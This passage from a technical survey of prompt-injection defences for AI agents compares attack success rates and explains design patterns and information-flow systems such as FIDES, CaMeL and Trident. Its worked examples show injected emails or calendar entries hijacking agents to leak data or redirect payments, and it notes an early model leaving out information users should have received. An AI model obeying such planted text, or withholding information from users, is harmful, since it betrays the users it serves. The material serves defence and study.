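| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | 4.8% | ctsd |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection | 8.5% | ctsd |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

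The three results for Opus 5 range from 0% to 4.8%, so a single figure for a model means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. OpenAI's models do much better when the attack comes in the user's own message, and GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of those attacks.

An attack success rate of zero in one test also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist later attacks. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 withstood every attack in Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, the successor model, Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in coding. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Either the model had become weaker on this kind of task or the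 attacks had improved, and either way a developer would have been wrong to rely on the earlier zero.

Something similar may be happening with Google's models. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security vendor and has an interest in promoting its benchmark, but if the claim is true, no known benchmark had recorded a successful attack on the model until this harder one.

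Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises a complete solution. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic presented its Opus 4.5 results as progress and said it was not claiming "the problem is solved". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% attack success rate against Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk. The companies' statements are stronger evidence than the usual vendor caution because both would gain a lot from being able to claim a complete solution.

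A defence without a guarantee can still be well worth having. Most attackers have less skill and patience than the attackers in these studies, and Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers stop some of the cruder attacks. Defences can also work better in combination. Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except a final check on the output, and in 5,000 attacks the model leaked a few fragments of its instructions but none of the secrets. Most of those defences had failed badly when used alone. Such imperfect protection may well be enough for an agent that can do only minor harm.

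Classifiers also block some legitimate text, and training can have odd side effects. Anthropic found two cases in which early versions of Opus 4.5 left out information a user should have received, and thinks its training against prompt injection probably caused this.

### Where a guarantee can come from

Moving a check outside the agent's model isn't enough by itself to give a guarantee. A classifier, for example, is another model reading the attacker's text, and Narisetty and colleagues note that an attacker can inject instructions into it too. A guarantee needs a check whose result the attacker's wording cannot change, which in practice means ordinary code applying a fixed rule.

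Deep and colleagues tested one such check, an output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system message. They recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But they counted a leak only when a secret, the chatbot's name or a long phrase appeared word for word, which is almost exactly what the filter looked for. Both the filter and the scoring could have missed a secret disclosed in altered form.

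A rule in code stops only the actions it forbids. In the forwarded-mail example from Costa et al., a rule that allows email only to colleagues would stop the attack every time, even if the model were completely fooled, but it would not stop a planted email from making the assistant send the manager a false summary.

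## Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a principle for the whole agent. Once the agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe for whoever receives it, so it can't include text that would hijack another agent or a link that leaks data. This principle is broader than a rule limiting who may receive email, which protects one tool against one kind of misuse.

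The principle is based on a worst-case assumption about the model. In a June 2025 post about the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison argued that anyone whose text reaches a model should be assumed to control its entire output, including every tool call it can make.

The simplest way to apply the principle is to take away the agent's tools when it starts reading untrusted content. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this prevents injections from causing extra leaks in agents that fix their plan in advance. In the proof, a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent leaks only what the reference agent would also leak.

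An agent has to give up its sending tool before it reads untrusted text. Suppose it reads a stranger's email, looks up a secret and then gives up the tool. An injection in the email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is gone. Giving up the tool between reading the email and looking up the secret is still too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

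The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and it covers leaks but not other harms, such as deleted files. It also doesn't require the agent to be useful, so, as Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses every call would pass. The assistant in the running example would fail its task under this rule, because it has to send an email after reading a calendar that strangers can write to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that let an agent do more while still limiting what untrusted text can influence.

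### Choosing from a list

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text in a tool's output can't hijack it. A shop's customer-service bot, for example, might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. The model translates the customer's request into one of these actions, and ordinary code carries it out. A customer who tries to trick the bot can only get it to pick a different action from the list.

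An agent like this can't read anything on the user's behalf, and it fails on requests that its developers did not foresee. For an assistant that manages files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that most of the work becomes writing commands in advance. The assistant also loses most of its ability to find files from a vague description, which was the main reason to use a model.

### Planning before reading

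The *plan-then-execute* pattern lets the agent read tool results but stops them from influencing which actions it takes. The model lists all the tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data, and the scaffold runs only those calls. For example, if the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to John Doe, the plan has one call that reads today's calendar and another that sends an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank for now.

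Suppose a stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the schedule to an outside address. The model reads the instruction while writing the body of the email and may well try to follow it. But the plan contains only one email, and its recipient is already set, so the attacker can't have the schedule sent elsewhere. The attacker can still change what the email says, so John Doe might receive a false schedule or a request, seemingly from the user, to approve a payment.

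The protection is weaker when the user's request leaves more of each tool call unspecified. If a user asks the agent to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday, the agent has to work out the recipients from past emails and meetings, which an attacker may be able to influence. Harmless-looking tools can also be dangerous together. If a file assistant's plan includes searching for files and moving them, an injection could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

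*PlanGuard* (2026) checks an ordinary agent's tool calls against a plan. A separate planner, which sees only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, lists the calls it expects. The scaffold blocks calls to any tool not on the list. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call fits the user's intent. This tolerates harmless differences in wording, but a security decision again depends on a model.

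### One reader per document

*Map-reduce* limits how much damage one malicious document can do. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. An ordinary agent reads all the files in one context, so instructions in one file could make it collect others and send them to the attacker. In the "map" step, the scaffold gives each file to a separate model that has no harmful tools and can only answer whether the file is an invoice. The "reduce" step then gathers the files marked as invoices and sends them.

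An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but gains very little, because a real invoice would have had the same effect. The reduce step is safe as long as it receives nothing that could contain instructions. It can be ordinary code, or a model that receives only checked values such as numbers. If that model also read the invoices to write a covering note, instructions hidden in an invoice could hijack it.

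The agent can no longer make judgements that require reading several documents together. It also misses any information the permitted answers don't cover. A shopping assistant built this way sorts each product review into fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ignores any other point a reviewer makes. If a résumé screener scores each applicant separately, an applicant can inflate their own score with planted text but can't lower a rival's.

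### A privileged model and a quarantined model

Map-reduce is a special case of a more general design. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted content but has no tools, and Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and passes values between the models.

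The privileged model can work with text it never sees by referring to it by name. When a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it under the name `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches and stores the email without showing it to the privileged model.
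4. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`.
5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and runs the quarantined model. It stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
6. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The email can't change what the privileged model does, because no part of the email enters that model's input. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

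An attacker who hijacks the quarantined model still controls what the variables contain. For example, the privileged model might use the quarantined model to extract an email address from a document, then send a message to the address stored in the variable. The attacker would choose the recipient, even though the privileged model followed the user's request correctly. The hijacked model can also misuse any private data it receives, for instance by hiding it in a draft reply.

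Willison called the design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a mistake in any new feature could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. A hijacked summary could also persuade the user to copy disguised private data into an attacker's website.

The privileged model can't respond to details it has not read. For example, it can't look through a software project's open issues, because strangers may have written them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes an extension for tasks like this. In *AgentSys* (2026), isolated worker agents read the tool results and return short values in a fixed format. With this isolation alone, 2.19% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. The full system completed 64.36% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent.

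### Writing a program

In the *code-then-execute* pattern, the model writes a program that can call tools and pass untrusted text to models without tools. A program for the schedule request might look like this:

```
events = read_calendar(today)
body = quarantined_model("Write these up as a schedule", events)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=body)
```

A hostile calendar entry can change `events` and `body` but not the third line. As with plan-then-execute, the attacker can't add a recipient but can rewrite the message.

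The program is more useful in longer tasks, where it can describe exactly how each result feeds into the next step. Other software can also analyse the program and trace each value from one tool to another, as Google DeepMind's CaMeL does to control where data may go. But the model has to write the program before it has seen the data. An agent that answers questions from a database, for example, can no longer look at the results and then choose a different query.

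### Removing the user's message

The five patterns above mostly assume that the user's message is safe. *Context minimisation* is for cases where it may not be, either because the user is hostile or because they have pasted in a stranger's text. The scaffold removes the message from the model's input once the model has acted on it. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a huge discount, the model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The scaffold then removes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply from the query results.

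The message still influences the query, and text in the database could still hijack the reply. In his 2025 post, Willison was "slightly confused" by this pattern, but understood it to work if the results can't contain any of the original message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply it to a chatbot that highlights relevant passages in medicine leaflets. A user can't make that chatbot invent medical advice, but might persuade it to skip a warning. The pattern also makes replies less responsive, because the model no longer has any part of the message that was left out of the query.

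### When a fixed plan fails

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little by using fixed plans, because untrusted data should very rarely determine which actions it takes. *Trident* (2026) assumes instead that agents are most useful when their next action depends on what they have just read. In its main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email about a team event. The email contains an invoice and several requests, and the user asks the agent to handle the requests and pay the invoice from the team account. The agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the email. A fixed plan would block a planted line with new bank details, but it couldn't finish the task.

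Plans can also fail when the user has not left any decisions to a stranger. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to plot last week's sales using a company's billing service. The plan calls an address that the service has retired, so the agent needs to find the new address and adjust to its data format. With a fixed plan, it can only repeat the failed call. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each test failure determines what the agent should look at next, and each fix can cause a different failure.

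A plan could include branches for likely problems, but nobody can list every error in advance. Branches also give the attacker some control, because if the plan's next step depends on what a web page contains, whoever writes the page can choose which branch the agent follows.

Tests have tended to hide this weakness. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions. Even so, *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed plan reduced the share of tasks completed from 64% to 43%, and that letting the plan change raised it to 58%. The six tasks can explain at most about six points of that loss. Most of the rest probably came from bad plans by GPT-4o-mini, the small model used in the study. A better planner might therefore lose much less on AgentDojo, but it still couldn't plan the caterer task in advance.

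### Letting the plan change under checks

DRIFT starts with a plan but lets the agent depart from it. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a planning model lists the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task. It also writes a checklist of the arguments each call should have, because an attacker might keep the planned tool and change only its arguments. For example, if the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a plan that lists only "book a flight" would also allow a flight from London to New York.

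A second component, the validator, compares each tool call with the plan and the checklist. If the agent calls a tool outside the plan, the validator allows the call when the tool only reads data. When the tool changes data or contacts a third party, a model judges whether the call fits the user's request. If it does, the validator adds the call to the plan. Otherwise, the agent has to ask the user.

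The third component removes injections. A model searches each tool result for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and ordinary code masks them before the result enters the agent's memory. This can catch attacks that involve no unusual tool calls, such as a planted instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer.

An attacker may still get past each of these checks. Reading can do harm, since a web search can leak secrets in its search terms and each new page may contain another injection. The validator and the injection remover both rely on models, so neither is guaranteed to work. Li and colleagues found that, before they added the injection remover, letting the plan change raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 5.4%. Xiang and colleagues, who include one of DRIFT's creators, think an adaptive attacker could still steer the agent and mislead its validator.

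Two other designs give the agent even more freedom. In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent predicts only which tools it might use next, and a check compares its next call with that prediction. The agent makes the prediction before it sees the latest tool result, so an injection in that result can't affect the prediction, but one from an earlier step could. *Twin Agent* (2026) has one agent explore untrusted content and send short hints to another agent that acts. Developers can trade usefulness for security by changing how much the hints may contain, but the design has no formal guarantee.

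### Separating the plan from the policy

Xiang and colleagues propose an architecture for general-purpose agents that separates the *plan*, which describes how the agent will try to do the task, from the *policy*, which sets out what it may do. The agent works in a loop:

1. An orchestrator, usually a model, writes a plan and a policy for the user's request.
2. An approver, usually another model, reviews both and can ask the user about anything ambiguous.
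3. An executor turns the next part of the plan into a tool call.
4. An enforcer checks the call against the policy and either allows or blocks it.
5. The executor reports the result to the orchestrator, which can propose changes to the plan or the policy.

The policy has to change because the permissions the agent needs often depend on information it doesn't have at the start. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and says the details are in a message from Bob. The strictest suitable policy would name the colleague and the channels, but the agent can get these details only by reading the message.

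The last step of the loop lets untrusted data influence both the plan and the policy. Xiang and colleagues accept this and argue that models have to make some of the resulting security decisions. For example, ordinary code can't easily tell whether a new address for the billing service is the official replacement or a risky new source of data. They would make such a model harder to fool by showing it only the proposed change, in a structured form, and not the text that prompted it.

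They also suggest having a model write small programs that check incoming data. If the agent needs a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program could accept only a number from the correct cell of a table. Another suggestion is to have the agent's model repeat every instruction it intends to follow. Code would then trace each one to its source and block those from untrusted text, or ask the user about them.

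This is a position paper, so it has no test results showing how well these ideas work. Structured data can also carry an attack, since an attacker may have chosen the names in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed showing coding agents only short method names from untrusted documentation, but Willison raised a similar doubt, that even a 30-character name could contain a harmful instruction.

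### Measuring an attacker's influence

*Trident* limits how much untrusted data can influence the plan. It uses three models. One plans without reading untrusted text, one reads untrusted text but has no permissions, and one writes the policy from trusted inputs alone. When the planner needs information from an email, it sends a query with a fixed set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries three.

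Ordinary code deducts these bits from a budget, β. It deducts from a second budget, σ, for other signals that an attacker can cause, such as a refused tool call. If everything else stays the same, the attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of observable actions. That is 1,024 sequences if the budgets total ten bits, and only one if they total zero, in which case the attacker can't change the agent's actions. The researchers checked the proof of this limit in Lean, a proof assistant.

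The budgets limit how many outcomes the attacker can choose from, but one of those outcomes could still be very harmful, so Trident also checks every call against rules an administrator has written. In the caterer example, the rules allow a payment of up to $5,000 to one of three approved vendors. The agent gets the account number from the company's own records, so false bank details in the email have no effect. But no trusted record gives the amount, so an attacker could still inflate the bill up to the limit. On a new benchmark of 45 tasks, Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack, more on average than the other defences the researchers tested.

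### Isolating applications from each other

If an assistant's third-party apps share one model and one memory, a malicious app can interfere with the others. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two ride-hailing apps. One app's instructions made the assistant add $10 to the other's fares, so the first app looked cheaper.

IsolateGPT runs each app in a separate process with its own model and memory. Apps can't contact each other directly. They send requests in a fixed format through a central hub, and ordinary code routes the messages, so text in a message can't hijack the router. The user has to approve exchanges between apps but can give lasting permission to avoid being asked repeatedly. For about three-quarters of the queries tested, isolation added less than 30% to the running time.

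Wu and colleagues isolate apps from each other but don't try to stop attacks within a single app. A malicious email can still take over the email app, but it can't get files from the cloud-storage app unless the user agrees. Of the 1,598 attacks they tested, 20.2% succeeded against an assistant without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning, so stopping those attacks depended on the user refusing.

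Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, found ways around IsolateGPT's protections. Malicious apps could disrupt or redirect a task through their output, and could manipulate the planner through their descriptions. ACE (short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute) combines isolation with a fixed plan, in three stages:

1. A model writes an abstract plan from the user's request without knowing which apps the user has installed. It invents the apps it needs, such as a document loader and a text summariser, and writes a short program that uses them.
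2. ACE matches each invented app to an installed one. It judges each possible match separately, so one app's description can't turn the model against a rival. Code then checks for forbidden flows of data, such as bank details going to an email app that isn't cleared to receive them.
3. Each app runs in its own container, a restricted environment with only the permissions it needs. ACE treats the app's output as plain data and never puts it in a planning model's prompt.

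In 1,054 test cases from the benchmark InjecAgent, no attacker's app ever ran. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because an app outside the plan cannot run. The benchmark did not measure whether an attacker could corrupt the data that an approved app returned. The best combination of models completed 75.2% of the user's tasks, and most failures occurred in matching the invented apps to real ones. The data-flow check depends on the user labelling every source of information correctly.

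### Can only specialised agents be secure?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They argue that developers can secure agents built for a particular application, in the sense of putting a known limit on an attacker's influence. They support this with ten case studies that analyse possible designs but don't test them against attackers. Even the safer designs leave some room for manipulation, so an applicant could still inflate a résumé score. The researchers recommend combining design patterns because no single one is likely to be enough.

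Dongol's proof is consistent with their doubts about general-purpose agents, since it doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every call as it goes. Those agents have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Xiang and colleagues agree that a design can't have a complete guarantee if models make some of its security decisions.

But they disagree about the goal. Human assistants are useful even though they sometimes fall for phishing emails, so Xiang and colleagues would accept a general-purpose agent that defeats easy attacks and makes successful ones expensive. This standard is much less reassuring for an agent that can move large sums of money, because a successful attack may be worth the expense.

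Trident challenges the claim more directly, since it has a proof and still lets the plan change. However, much of its practical protection comes from rules that an administrator writes for each domain, such as a list of approved vendors, and these effectively specialise the agent. The researchers concede that no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants when the request is completely open, such as "Do what Jane's email says".

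Whether an agent has to read untrusted text before deciding what to do may matter more than how specialised it is. An assistant for email, calendars and files handles a wide range of tasks, but it can follow a fixed plan for many of them. An agent that only repairs failing tests is far more specialised, yet it can't choose its next step until it has read the latest error log, which may contain text written by a stranger.

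## Tracking where data came from

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding tool calls, but the attacker may still choose what goes into the planned ones, such as the recipient of a message. *Information-flow control* prevents this by labelling each piece of data with how far the agent may trust it and who may see it. The labels follow the data as the agent copies, combines and summarises it, and ordinary code checks them before each tool call. Nothing written in an email can change its label from untrusted to trusted.

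### Labels and how they combine

The simplest scheme that Costa and colleagues describe gives each piece of data two labels. An *integrity* label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label marks it as public or secret.

| Integrity | Confidentiality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Public | The user's request (by default) |
| Trusted | Secret | A result from the company's own database |
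| Untrusted | Public | A web page |
| Untrusted | Secret | A stranger's email to the user |

When an agent mixes data, the result takes the more restrictive value of each label. Suppose it writes a paragraph using a sales figure from the company database and a claim from a web page. The paragraph is untrusted, because the page's author may have influenced it, and secret, because it may reveal the figure.

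The labels form a mathematical structure called a *lattice*. They have an order, written ⊑, in which a ⊑ b means that data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. Here trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret. It may look odd that untrusted ranks above trusted, but the order measures restriction. Treating trusted data as untrusted is safe, and the reverse is not. The *join* of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label that is at or above both, so for the paragraph:

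(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

A more detailed scheme replaces the label "secret" with a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Cho may read one document, and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a text that draws on both. Integrity labels can likewise list everyone who could have written the data, and the join of two labels is the union of their lists.

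Labels affect what an agent can do only when a policy uses them. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments are labeled trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The confidentiality policy can't prevent hijacking by itself, since a hijacked agent could still send a message to someone permitted to read it, but it limits what the attacker can extract.

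The integrity policy follows rules that K. J. Biba published in 1977. As Narisetty and colleagues explain them, a program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. Both rules are necessary, because the first makes an agent untrusted once it has read a stranger's email, and the second stops an untrusted agent from authorising a payment. The agent can regain its level only through a trusted channel, for example if the user approves the payment. *SPA* (2026) notes that confidentiality labels follow a separate model by Bell and LaPadula, which keeps sensitive data from anyone not authorised to receive it.

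### Why a simple tracker blocks too much

Software can track exactly which values go into a sum in an ordinary program, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt affected a language model's output. The safe choice is to give the output the join of the labels on everything in the prompt. An agent's history only grows, so the label of the whole history, called the *context label*, can only become more restrictive. After the agent reads one email from a stranger, every later call is labeled untrusted.

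This stops attacks, but it also keeps the agent from completing many tasks. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, an ordinary planner completed 75% of AgentDojo's office tasks without their policies and 37% with them enforced. In the Slack environment, its completion rate fell from 93% to 20%.

In the extreme case, every piece of data ends up with every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. A policy based on these estimates would allow more tasks but could not give the same certainty as fixed labels. FIDES and CaMeL instead keep untrusted data out of the planner's context, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains.

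### How FIDES works

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, handles a task as follows:

1. The system message and the user's request start out as trusted and public. Code wrapped around each tool labels the data that the tool returns. It can label each field separately, so an email may have a trusted date and an untrusted body.
2. When a result arrives, FIDES compares the label on each part with the context label. The planner sees any part that would leave the context label unchanged. FIDES stores every other part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
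3. If the planner needs something from a hidden text, it can send a question to a quarantined model. The planner also fixes the type of the answer, such as yes or no, or free text. *Constrained decoding* enforces the type by preventing the model from generating anything else.
4. The answer goes into a new variable. Its label is the join of the context label and the labels of every variable that the quarantined model read.
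5. The planner may open a variable and read its contents, but this raises the context label.
6. When the planner requests a tool call, FIDES fills in the variables. Ordinary code then checks the labels on the call and its arguments against the tool's policy. In the tests, the planner received a message whenever the code blocked a call, so it could try something else.

Willison's two-model design hides all untrusted text from the privileged model. FIDES hides only data that would change the context label, so the trusted parts of a result still reach its planner. FIDES also labels a call and its arguments separately, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body.

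This design suits tasks that Costa and colleagues call *data-independent*, meaning that one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve the task whatever data the tools return. More formally, let S(d) be the set of action sequences, excluding queries to the model, that solve the task when the stored data is d. The task is data-independent if some sequence belongs to every S(d).

Sending a colleague the top three emails in an inbox is data-independent, because the agent can fetch the emails and pass them on by name without reading them. Summarising them is also data-independent if a quarantined model writes the summary. Adding a meeting to the calendar only if an email requests one is *data-dependent*, because the right tool calls depend on what the emails contain. The researchers classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as data-dependent, mostly in banking and Slack.

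### Summarising emails for a manager

The table compares FIDES with a simple tracker that shows the planner everything. It uses the earlier example of an agent summarising project emails for the user's manager, where one email tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The comparison assumes that the user's request includes the manager's address.

| Step | Context label, simple tracker | Context label, FIDES | What FIDES hides |
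|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Nothing |
| The agent fetches the emails | Untrusted, secret | Trusted, public | The emails (untrusted, secret) |
| A model writes the summary | Untrusted, secret | Trusted, public | The summary (untrusted, secret) |
| The planner requests the email to the manager | Untrusted, so the policy blocks the call | Trusted, so the policy allows the call | The summary, until FIDES puts it in the email |

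With the simple tracker, the planner reads the planted instruction and may try to forward the message. The policy blocks that call, but it also blocks the email to the manager, because both calls come from a context that contains a stranger's text. With FIDES, only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and that model has no forwarding tool. The planner's context is still trusted when it requests the email to the manager.

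If the manager did not receive the original emails, the confidentiality policy alone would block sending the summary. FIDES's email policy makes an exception when the call is trusted, on the assumption that the user wanted the disclosure. This is a form of *robust declassification*, which *Flowsh* (2026) describes as letting data go to an unauthorised reader only if an attacker could not have influenced the decision to send it.

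The attacker can still influence the wording of the summary. A hijacked quarantined model could leave the summary empty or fill it with private details from the other emails. A policy requiring every argument to be trusted would prevent this but would also block the task, because no summary of a stranger's email can be trusted.

### Why a yes or no carries one bit

For a data-dependent task, the planner has to learn something from the untrusted text. If the user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request, FIDES can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and let the planner read the answer. However long the emails are, the planner receives only "true" or "false". An attacker who controls that answer can choose between at most two ways for the planner to continue, which is one bit of influence, far less than free text would allow.

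A yes or no from untrusted text is still untrusted, so a strict policy would block the calendar entry once the planner had read the answer. FIDES can add the answer's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues think a yes or no by itself is unlikely to hijack an agent.

The limit covers only what the planner learns. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable that FIDES passes to the calendar, so the attacker can still choose the time and the participants. One bit can also do harm if the agent uses it to decide whether to pay a bill, and the bits add up over several answers, as they do in Trident's budget. The AgentDojo tests did not measure how well this feature works, because the researchers found it unnecessary for most tasks and left constrained decoding out.

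### FIDES's results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES against static attacks on AgentDojo in 2025, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner using GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either.

The benchmark's scoring counted three successful injections against FIDES even with checks enabled, but after inspecting them, the researchers did not count them as successes. In cases like these, they found that the policy had blocked the call, that it deliberately allowed the action, or that the attack had changed only the text of a reply. Changed text can still mislead a user, for example by recommending a hotel the attacker chose.

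The checks stopped every attack on both planners, so FIDES's advantage is that it completes more tasks with the checks on. The table shows the average share of tasks completed across the four environments when there was no attack.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary planner, checks on | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50% | 61% |

FIDES therefore completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. It still completed far fewer than an agent with no checks. With o1 and the checks off, it came within 6.3 points of the ordinary planner, so most of the remaining loss came from the policies rather than the extra work of handling variables. Many of the blocked tasks should be blocked, such as making a payment after reading instructions in an untrusted file. Others failed because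 GPT-4o confused the names of variables or read untrusted data it didn't need. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The finding that no attacks succeeded depends on two choices that favoured the defence. First, the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a real deployment has no list of attacks to work from. Second, the policies for actions such as payments checked only the label on the call, not those on its arguments, so a payment could still go through if the planner took the account number from an untrusted variable. The design allows a stricter policy for a payment's recipient, but the tests did not use one. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) points out that most attacks in these benchmarks are attempts to redirect the agent to a new task, so the benchmarks rarely test whether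 an attacker can change a value inside a call that the user wanted.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks data through a program. It uses the code-then-execute pattern. The privileged model writes the program in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter attaches to every value a list of its sources and a list of who may read it.

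Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. The program might be:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(to=address, body="We meet at three")
```

A stranger who can post in the channel could plant a false address. With two models and no tracking, the program would send the message to the stranger. CaMeL records that `address` came from the channel. Before the interpreter runs the last line, it passes the call, the arguments and their records to a policy. The policy is an ordinary Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy that accepts recipients only from trusted sources would deny this call. CaMeL can also ask the user to approve such an action.

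Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Later tests suggest that 77% is optimistic for other settings. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly generated attack cases. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but only 27.5% utility. A filter that uses a language model to clean the input let through 7.5% of attacks and had 90% utility.

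Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for data it has not seen. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's format from its output, but CaMeL's model must be told in advance whether a calendar tool returns a list of events or a block of text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of these formats to complete a reasonable share of tasks. The researchers regard writing them as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

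CaMeL also checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, so a long program may run for hours before the interpreter blocks its last step. *CaMeLoT* adds a check before any tool runs. It turns the program into a diagram of possible steps and uses a *model checker*, which searches every path through the diagram for rule violations. One rule is that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment may come from an untrusted source. If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns a path that violates it, and the privileged model tries to repair the program. The check can reject some safe programs because it assumes a loop might run any number of times.

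### ROPE

FIDES and CaMeL restrict what the planner can see. *ROPE* (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement; Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets an ordinary agent read everything and choose each step as it goes, but restricts where the values in its most dangerous calls may come from. *ROPE* starts from the observation that the same value can be acceptable in one task and suspicious in another. An address from Lily's email is right if the user asked for a reply to Lily, but not if the user asked for a message to someone else.

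Before deployment, a developer lists every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with its *sensitive parameters*, such as the recipient of a payment. Each parameter gets a default rule from a short list:

| Rule | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Request only | Values in the user's request or verified identity |
| Named source | Those values, plus any in authenticated content from a source the user named |
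| Own records | Values in the request, the user's identity or the user's own records, such as past orders |
| Fixed value | Only the value or values chosen from the request |
| Explicit permission | None, unless the request names the target (for example, a repository to delete) |
| Free | Anything, for parameters such as the text of an email |

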